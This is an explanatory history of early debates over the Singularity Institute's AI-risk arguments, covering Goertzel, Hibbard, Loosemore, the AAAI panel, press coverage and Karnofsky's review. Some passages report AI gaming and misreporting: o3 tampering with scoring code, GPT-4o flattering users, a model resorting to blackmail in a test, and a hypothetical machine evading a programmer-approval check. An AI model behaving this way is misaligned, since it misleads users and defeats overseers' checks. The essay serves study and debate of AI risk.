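Goertzel had given up the title of director of research at the institute but was still one of its advisers when he turned against its central belief. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) was a response to the many commenters on his blog who hoped his OpenCog project would fail. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure an AI was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

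By the "scary idea" he meant the claim that building an advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity, as he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could. He objected to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and said he had never found a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four claims he often heard:

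1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for ours.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI had a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff would probably leave a machine that didn't respect people's right to exist.

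Goertzel found the first claim plausible but thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. Some psychopaths are clever and feel very little for anyone, which is a problem for this suggestion. The first claim is still weak, because engineers don't pick minds at random.

Goertzel objected to the second claim, arguing that human values have changed constantly through history and survived, so they must be fairly robust. The institute's supporters, however, used "fragile" to describe the risk of leaving something out when copying values into a machine. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that had every human value except a dislike of boredom, and that might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated for ever. The history of people who already have those values is little evidence about that risk. But nobody had shown how accurate the copy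 must be, so Goertzel could still fairly call the claim unproved.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had very obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. Yudkowsky had allowed for years of human work before the critical point, so they differed more about how much the warning would help than about the early stages. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely the fourth claim was. He wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

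One answer was that, as programmers know, untested parts of a program usually contain mistakes, and the behaviour of an AI far cleverer than its makers would be untested. This is a good reason not to assume that things will go well by default. But Goertzel had asked for an argument that most such mistakes would be fatal, and this answer doesn't provide one. The institute's short summary of 2010 was a start, but a full argument didn't appear until Bostrom's book.

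### Was a proof possible?

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. He argued that any proof about a real machine depends on physics, which physicists sometimes revise, and that people's idea of safety is too vague and changeable to turn into a precise goal. He also suspected that any AI intelligent enough to matter, running on affordable hardware, would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would have needed an impractically large amount of computing power.

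In 2008, Yudkowsky had partly answered the point about physics. He wanted a proof that the AI would go on choosing actions by the same standard however often it rewrote itself, perhaps a billion times, not a proof that those actions would turn out well. He thought testing wouldn't be enough. If each rewrite independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption in a billion rewrites would be about 63 per cent. Reducing that to 0.1 per cent would require an error rate of one in a trillion, which no practical series of tests could establish.

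This reduces what the proof must cover about the outside world, though it still assumes that the hardware works as described. It doesn't address Goertzel's second doubt, because a machine can keep a badly chosen standard just as reliably. He has been right so far about the third. The most capable AIs are neural networks whose makers can't predict their behaviour in detail, and nobody has proved any of them safe.

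Goertzel instead wanted researchers to build and experiment with early general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence. Once this work had produced a solid theory, humanity could decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He was more worried about malicious people misusing early AIs than about a hard takeoff. He also thought people would die if AI were delayed, because it could help cure diseases, and suggested that his opponents' caution was "killing my grandma".

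If a hard takeoff could start from an early AI, the experiments themselves would be dangerous. No system has set off a hard takeoff so far, and researchers have learned a great deal from studying real models, including that some will resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Goertzel's approach has worked better than the institute's here. But the last step of his plan depends on the same collective "we" that Yudkowsky had found missing from Bill Joy's proposal. Companies went on to stronger systems without waiting for a solid theory, and humanity has made no collective decision.

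The disagreement stayed friendly. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with what the two agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity was on a risky course.

The philosopher Colin Allen raised a more practical difficulty in a short commentary on Yudkowsky's chapter about AI and global risk, a version of which appeared in a 2012 collection. He did not dispute the advice to choose the right goal and not to trust a system outside the conditions in which it was tested, but he compared it to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining how anyone would get there. Allen argued that the route matters because an AI that reasons step by step from explicit statements will fail differently from one that learns from examples, and one developed from self-driving cars may be dangerous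 in different ways from one developed from military robots.

The institute could reply that its argument was meant to apply however AGI was developed, since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself and gather resources. But an argument this general can give people a reason to worry without helping them work out what to check.

### Hibbard's happy machines

In 2001 Hibbard proposed giving machines the goal of human happiness, which they would learn to recognise. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might make tiny smiley faces instead, in a chapter he sent in draft to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) called the chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked readers to report any gross mistakes.

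Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He also said that the criticism of his 2001 design was out of date, because he had replaced it in 2004 with a design that had two layers. In the first, the machine learns what counts as happiness from people's expressions of agreement or disagreement. In the second, it learns to act in ways that produce what it has learned to recognise. If it started to mistake drawings for people, its teachers could correct it.

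Yudkowsky's fullest answer came in 2011. He repeated that even a million examples might not rule out every tiny smiley face. He added that even if the teachers managed to exclude every drawing and doll, the machine would try to make as many real smiling faces as the available matter allowed, which would be little better. Hibbard's objection was about whether the machine could tell a smile from a drawing of one, while Yudkowsky was arguing that smiles were the wrong thing to ask for.

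Chatbot developers later adopted a method much like Hibbard's two layers, though it doesn't seem to have come from him. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the program scores highly. The method made chatbots far more helpful and polite. It also produced a mild version of the failure Yudkowsky described, because people like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days, as Hibbard would have hoped, but Yudkowsky's worry was about a machine too powerful for its makers to correct.

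Hibbard kept working on the problem. His list of his own writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* includes a May 2012 paper on machines that cheat by deceiving themselves. A machine designed to make its camera show smiling people can succeed by taping a photograph over the lens. Hibbard proposed giving the machine a model of the world and having it judge each plan by what the model predicts will happen to the people. Taping up the photograph leaves them no happier, so the plan scores badly. But somebody still has to define happiness within the model. In September 2012 he published a note on an error in his 2001 article. That December the institute gave him a prize for the best paper on AI safety at a conference and made him a research associate.

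Hibbard never stopped arguing for public control of AI. In 2006 he complained that the first Singularity Summit had no speaker who wanted to regulate AI without banning it, and he later wrote that AI's social and political dangers were more serious than the technical ones. Yudkowsky had challenged him on the SL4 list to name one specific rule that governments could enforce. From 2015 Hibbard campaigned for a requirement that developers disclose what their advanced systems are for and how they work. This is a better answer to Yudkowsky's challenge than he had in 2003, because an inspector can check whether developers have disclosed this information more easily than whether a system is Friendly. Disclosure wouldn't make a dangerous system safe, and some critics feared that open publication would teach careless or malicious people to build one.

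### Loosemore's contradiction

Richard Loosemore of Wells College thought Hibbard had been right about the smiley faces and extended his objection to all such stories. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014), refers to the idea that a computer told to maximise human pleasure might connect everyone to a supply of dopamine. The institute's website had a similar example, in which a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet the institute called a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

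Loosemore believed the machine's design contained a contradiction. Any intelligent machine would know that it can be wrong, because its concepts are fuzzy, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its reasoning short when it runs out of time. Yet the story works only if the machine doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of a mistake. He called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that a machine will treat its own conclusions as beyond question even while it knows that they are often unsound.

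He blamed the assumption on a particular kind of AI, one that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and reasons from them by logic. No such design had ever worked at a human level. His alternative was a system of huge numbers of simple parts that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement of a goal controls such a system, so one badly worded goal can't ruin it. He cited human beings as about seven billion working examples. He also predicted that a badly designed logical AI would detect its contradiction and rebuild itself in the safer form.

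Yudkowsky had answered the central point three years earlier. He said that an AI is nothing more than its code, though even competent programmers tend to picture a ghost that reads the code and decides whether to follow it. A machine that understands what its makers meant will therefore act on it only if its code gives it that goal. Similarly, people can know that natural selection gave us sexual desire because it led to children and still use contraception.

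Knowing that it can be wrong doesn't give the machine a reason to change its goal. A chess program whose calculations might be wrong has grounds for checking them again, but not for questioning the goal of winning. Similarly, the nanny might check whether it has chosen the wrong dose, since that would reduce the total pleasure. But if the amount of pleasure is its only standard, the programmers' protest doesn't reveal a mistake by that standard, and the machine has no reason to carry out the rebuilding that Loosemore predicted.

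Loosemore made a better argument about safeguards, suggesting that a separate piece of code compare the machine's plans with what its programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had considered this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that before consulting them if it had been told to consult them first. He is right that this would break the check if the check is a firm rule about the order of events, but if it is a score to maximise, rewiring their brains would be an effective way to raise it. A clever machine might also follow the firm rule but ask its question in a misleading way. A good check is therefore possible in principle, but someone has to write it correctly, which is the problem the institute had already been describing.

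The AIs that arrived in the following decade look more like Loosemore's preferred design than the one he attacked. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own, and nobody writes its goals down as a list of statements. A user who asks such a model whether a dopamine drip is what people mean by happiness will get the answer no, with an explanation. The golem-like machine that misunderstands plain English now seems an unlikely danger, and the critics deserve some credit for saying so.

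However, at least one AI model has acted against its user's wishes even though it could describe them correctly. In 2025 the research group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring code. When the researchers asked it whether the user would want this, it said no. The tasks were small, and further training can make such cheating rarer, but Loosemore had argued that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous could not be built to behave this way.

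## How AI researchers, the press and donors received the institute

Hanson, Hibbard and Loosemore had read the institute's arguments closely, but most outsiders judged it after much less reading. A panel of leading AI researchers discussed an intelligence explosion in 2008 and 2009 and thought it unlikely. Journalists mostly wrote about Ray Kurzweil and living forever. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell read far more than either group. In 2012 he advised donors not to support the institute, but a foundation he led went on to give it about $14 million.

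### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. The AAAI lists twenty-five panel members. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel, and the others included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics. None of them worked for the institute, although Thrun had spoken at its first Summit.

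Part of the panel's job was to respond to the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The AAAI traced this fear to Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's Singularity, popular films and Asimov's Laws. It did not mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the institute.

The members talked by e-mail and phone for several months, and nineteen of them met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The place was symbolic because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering. The chairs were careful to limit the comparison, since the biologists had halted some experiments because their field was moving so fast, while AI researchers tended to be disappointed by how slowly theirs was moving.

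In August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and the "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Members suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. They wanted more attention to nearer-term problems, such as criminals who put AI into computer viruses, machines that appear to have feelings, and legal liability when an automated system causes harm.

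The panel didn't dismiss the subject, however. Members agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely each version was. The institute wanted much the same research but considered it far more urgent.

At least one member, David McAllester, disagreed with the overall view. He chaired the group that dealt with pace and control. He told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that he expected an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the process repeats. Fortnow described their conversation in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester wouldn't commit to a date, but thought the Singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.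 He expected that people would be able to converse easily with computers before then. Fortnow thought there would never be a Singularity, because people reason in ways that no machine can.

Horvitz and Selman reported no vote and gave very little of the reasoning behind the panel's scepticism. Their summary is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they were right. When Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky why the panel's opinion didn't worry him, Yudkowsky said he had no evidence that its members had made more than a snap judgement about a subject outside their field, and he wanted to see their reasons. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had never written up his main arguments compactly for a standard journal, and had not asked any of the panel for theirs. This was a fair reply, since the institute produced a short summary of its case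 only later.

Opinion among AI researchers changed within about five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great need for immediate action and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". By this account, the institute's arguments had less effect than technical progress. The panel's 2009 discussions also led to a more lasting project, according to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). The study, based at Stanford University, publishes periodic reports on AI's effects.

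A commentary printed with the panel's report in a scholarly collection (Horvitz and Selman (2012), in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*) took the Singularity seriously but did not think it needed campaigners. The commentary contrasted it with climate change and argued that no one needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

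### A mention in the textbook

The institute did better with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Timelines notes that the third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. About 1,200 universities used the book, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*.

Russell (2019) recalled in *Human Compatible* that the first edition of his textbook with Norvig, in 1995, had already ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised good and bad possibilities without reaching a firm conclusion. In the 2009 edition, they gave a paragraph or two to each of five risks, including unemployment and misuse, and three and a half pages to a sixth, that success in AI "might mean the end of the human race".

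They described three ways an AI could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It could misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- Its designers could give it the wrong goal. If they told it to minimise human suffering, it might kill everyone as soon as possible, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
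- It could learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious danger and quoted Good's argument to explain it.

They also argued that neither a fixed goal nor a changeable one is safe. A powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. An AI that can revise its values might learn that people kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, notice that human brains are primitive next to its own, and conclude that it may kill people. Yudkowsky had considered the same problem in 2004, when he proposed that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more.

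Russell and Norvig credited Yudkowsky with the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while allowing for mistakes in their own designs. They described the task as setting up "checks and balances" for AIs that change over time. At least one LessWrong reader doubted that Yudkowsky meant this.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gave the danger only three and a half of its more than 1,100 pages, and cited the argument without necessarily accepting it. But it presented the danger as a technical problem about goals, without the talk of immortality that put many researchers off, and it reached students who would never have joined SL4. Norvig, its co-author, had spoken at the Summit in 2007, so the conference may have helped, though the textbook had taken up the question before the institute was founded.

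A few working researchers were more enthusiastic. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks, whom he describes as the lead AGI developer at Google, advising AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks had worked with Ben Goertzel before joining Google, so he already belonged to the small community trying to build general AI.

### What the newspapers and magazines wrote

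The New York Times reported on the panel in a front-page article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, on 25 July 2009, before the panel's chairs published their summary. The headline was nearly the opposite of the panel's conclusion. The researchers told the newspaper that they mostly discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence, and that HAL was a long way off. They worried about lost jobs, robots that kill without human control, and criminals who might impersonate people with synthetic voices. Mitchell came away wanting to speak out about the collection of personal data. Fortnow thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

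The *Times* presented Bill Joy as the pessimist about superintelligence and Kurzweil as the optimist, and did not mention the institute. Horvitz said that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven.

The science journalist John Horgan had made the same comparison a year earlier, in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In the first part of his article, copied in Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), he argued from the complexity of the brain. Enthusiasts reasoned that a brain has about a quadrillion connections, each handling about ten signals a second, or ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan accepted that supercomputers would probably pass this figure within a decade, and one did in 2011. But he doubted that the figure measured everything a brain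 does. Neuroscientists had no theory of how a brain produces a mind, and the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel told him that "no one has the foggiest notion".

This is a strong objection to uploading, which requires copying a particular brain in great detail. It is much weaker against the institute, because engineers might build an intelligent machine without copying a brain. Yudkowsky later told Horgan, in an interview for Scientific American, that he did not expect the first powerful AIs to come from neuroscience. Horgan also reported that the best computers could not tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to, but about five years later neural networks were learning to do this from labelled photographs. Selman said that this sort of progress had changed researchers' minds.

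In his conclusion, quoted in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" and wanted engineers to work on poverty, disease and climate change instead. *Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the issue, complained that the science press had been printing respectful, credulous articles about the Singularity. It also pointed out that enthusiasts tended to predict that immortality would arrive just soon enough for them to benefit.

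Reporters who attended the Summits were also often dismissive. At the 2009 Summit in New York, a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) skipped several talks to "spare my sanity", then heard a moderator ask whether scientists should still be doing science instead of devoting themselves to AI. Horgan called the 2008 Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, and accused the *New York Times* of publishing "an enormous puff piece" about Kurzweil in 2010.

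Carl Zimmer, another science writer, was sceptical at first in 2009 but became less certain. In *Can You Live Forever?*, he compared Kurzweil's old forecasts with what had happened. Kurzweil had been right that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, but wrong that new treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009. Zimmer then telephoned scientists, expecting them to laugh. The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns said that uploading a mind was "not going to happen", but that robots with humanlike mental abilities were only a matter of time. The psychologist Gary Marcus worried that people might build a machine that could make itself more intelligent without their help, and thought they should start planning for it.

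Marcus's worry was close to the institute's, but Zimmer did not connect the two. He mentioned the institute because Kurzweil was one of its directors, and wrote nothing about Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. One drawback of appearing with Kurzweil was that press coverage could overlook the institute's own ideas.

Yudkowsky had complained that people usually responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning a film, but journalists were more likely to mention religion. Horgan's two articles, the *Spectrum* introduction, Zimmer's report, the *Times* article and *Singularity Watch*, a short item in the religious magazine *First Things*, all used religious comparisons. Only three of the six named a famous film machine (HAL twice and Skynet once), and only the *First Things* item did so near the beginning. The sample is small and unsystematic, but it suggests that journalists found Kurzweil's promise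 of eternal life more striking than the danger of killer robots.

### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, studied the resemblance more carefully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both divide the world sharply into good and bad, express alienation from the present world, and look forward to a new one where people will live in purified bodies. For the technologists, the slow, mortal body is the bad side, and the purified body is a machine or a simulation. Geraci also argued that such promises win prestige and money for robotics and AI. He did not claim that the resemblance makes the forecasts false.

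His description fits Kurzweil well and the institute only partly. The Extropians hoped for new bodies, and Yudkowsky's early plan to bring about the Singularity sounds like a plan for salvation. But in the apocalyptic writings God guarantees the victory of good, and in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books technological progress guarantees a good outcome in much the same way. By 2006 the institute was warning that the default outcome was extinction and that success depended on solving a technical problem. That pessimism gave its members less reason for wishful thinking, though people who expect to help save the world still have a flattering reason to believe it is in danger.

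Horgan later asked Yudkowsky what was wrong with calling the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether a self-improving AI would keep finding bigger improvements depends on computer science, and that some people would be escapist either way. He compared Horgan's approach to deciding that there are no goblins in the closet because only silly people believe in them, instead of opening the door to look. *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, published by IEET, an institute sympathetic to transhumanism, also rejected Horgan's conclusion.

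An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison with religion might change your view. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion is possible, and that a quasi-religious movement would have had a 60 per cent chance of growing up around the idea if it is possible and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing the movement should then lower your estimate only slightly, to about 16 per cent, so Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance can't settle the question.

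The comparison is more useful for deciding how far to trust the members' own judgement. A group that admires its leader, shares a special vocabulary and thinks the future depends on its work may stop noticing good objections. Yudkowsky recognised this risk in his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", where he argued that any group drifts towards cultish behaviour unless its members constantly work against it. Outsiders could reasonably ask whether the institute's members were doing so, as Karnofsky did in 2012.

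### Karnofsky's objections

GiveWell's readers had been asking about the institute for years. GiveWell (2010) had already said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. In May 2012, after reading most of what the institute had published, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he still did not consider it a strong choice, and raised three main objections to its argument.

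Karnofsky thought a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute believed its proof was airtight and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the machine were switched on. He called this "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts often prove a system secure and later find an error in the proof or in their definition of security. Cryptographers had had decades to learn from such mistakes, but the institute would have only one attempt.

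He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. It does not drive the car. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result, and they differ in what happens next:

- A tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
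- An agent carries the action out.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the Oracles that Bostrom and Wilson had discussed on SL4. He thought people usually imagined an Oracle as an agent locked in a box, with its own goals and a reason to trick its way out. A tool would have no goals, so it might make mistakes but would have no reason to deceive anyone. Researchers could use it to study how to build safer machines, and could test their ideas before relying on them. He argued that almost all existing software worked this way, and he had found no clear explanation of why a general AI could not.

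Finally, he thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific events. Specialised programs might transform the world before anyone built a general AI, which would make any earlier theory useless. Or intelligence and friendliness might be hard to separate, since programmers usually judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

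Multiplying these figures gives the theory less than a 1 per cent chance of being both relevant and successful (0.1 × 0.1), though Karnofsky did not do this calculation himself. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity was worth paying for. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, and noted that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar did too. The two men wanted donations only from people who thought the institute had good arguments and could do the work.

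### Karnofsky on the organisation

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute could do the work. He liked the new managers and enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing, but he made these complaints about the organisation:

- It had few impressive endorsements. Its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views on Friendliness.
- It had not tested itself by trying to do something that outsiders would recognise as an achievement, such as making a commercially useful invention.
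- Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, without much evidence. He compared Yudkowsky's essays to enjoyable essays about basketball, which don't prove that their author can play.
- It spent most of its time on blog posts, popular books and rationality training, and little on AI or the theory of Friendliness.
- The theft of 2009 had cost it about 22 per cent of that year's budget, and it had never explained the loss properly.

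He thought the staff's belief in their superior rationality was harmful because, when outsiders rejected an argument, the staff could conclude that the outsiders were bad at reasoning and leave the argument as it was. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser read a draft of the review and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in print. In the later discussion he was more critical of the institute than Karnofsky had been. He wrote that *Nonprofits for Dummies* recommended a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He thought these failures came from a gap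 in rationality more than a lack of money, which supported Karnofsky's complaint about an institute that taught rationality.

Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for a serious criticism and answered the part about tools. He said that many clever people had proposed different safe designs, and that the institute could hardly have been expected to answer this one in advance because it was not as obvious as Karnofsky thought. He also argued that Google Maps was a misleading example because it ranks routes by time or distance, which users understand. A plan to cure cancer might have thousands of steps and side effects, and the machine would have to select which ones to mention. Selecting them well would require a model of what people care about, which is a large part of the problem of Friendliness. Rewarding the machine for plans that users approved would also encourage it to make bad plans sound good.

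Tallinn had raised a simpler objection in 2011, suggesting that a tool would be trivial to turn into an agent. Karnofsky had considered that people might do this to gain power. He thought the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents, since anyone that reckless would probably ignore a theory of Friendliness.

The history of language models supports both sides. The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, because they produced text and left the user to decide what to do with it. Researchers learned a great deal by experimenting with them, as he had hoped. But companies soon connected them to web browsers, e-mail and programming software, because customers wanted them to do the work and not just describe it. By 2026 such agents were a normal commercial product. Customer demand was enough to get them built, without anyone malicious racing for power, and their makers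 did not wait for a complete theory of how to make them safe.

### What changed

The institute had begun its management reforms before the review appeared. In 2013 it shifted from outreach to mathematical research, which addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the staff were neglecting their main purpose. The shift did not address his fear of relying on a theory that nobody could test, because the institute now put most of its effort into such a theory.

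Karnofsky also changed his mind, mainly about AI risk as a cause. In 2016, as head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, he wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He had originally assumed that experts must have good reasons for being unconcerned. The AAAI panel had recommended explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, but Karnofsky talked to many experts and found little explanation. He concluded that no academic field had studied the question properly.

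Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 but was critical of its research. After consulting its technical advisers and outside reviewers, it compared the work they had reviewed to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. In 2017 it awarded the institute $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had strongly praised the institute's new paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It gave more than $2 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, and a committee of advisers helped set the amounts.

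These grants made Open Philanthropy one of the institute's largest supporters, though Karnofsky had not necessarily accepted its original plan. In 2017 the foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million, about twice the total of its grants to the institute, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He mainly hoped to influence a company that built AI systems and could experiment on them. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

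### Later histories

As AI companies grew rich, writers returned to the institute's early years to trace the origins of the companies' ideas. The best-known critical account is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics research team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement the paper criticises. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a philosophy of spreading through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority).

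Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of utopia, and that they descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. They think this tradition explains why companies are trying to build AGI. They say the attempt concentrates power and harms people now, through exploited labour and biased systems, and that talk of extinction distracts from these problems.

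The evidence for shared membership is strong. Many of the same people wrote to the Extropians' list, joined SL4, spoke at the Summits and later worked with the effective altruists. Some more recent evidence also supports the connection with eugenics. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a message he sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said the message did not represent his views.

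Critics of the account object that shared membership doesn't prove a shared purpose. In 2023, James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Hughes was defending his own movement, but he was right that many transhumanists had been socialists or social democrats. Ozy Brennan, a writer close to the rationalists, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label combines people who disagree about important questions. For example, some of these people want to speed up the development of AGI, while the institute now wants to stop it.

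The account also has the same limitation as the comparison with religion. An idea's origins can help explain who paid for it and whose interests its supporters overlooked, but they can't show whether a machine would resist being switched off. Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, disputes more of the forecasts directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that exponential trends always end and that "intelligence" is too vague a quantity for anyone to assume a machine could keep increasing it. He also attributes both the hope of a technological paradise and the fear of a lethal superintelligence to the belief that technology has almost no limits.

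Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for a defined purpose, which engineers can test, instead of machines meant to do everything. Their recommendation is close to the preference for tools that Karnofsky expressed in 2012. Following it would also prevent the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears, although he disagrees with Gebru and Torres about almost everything else.
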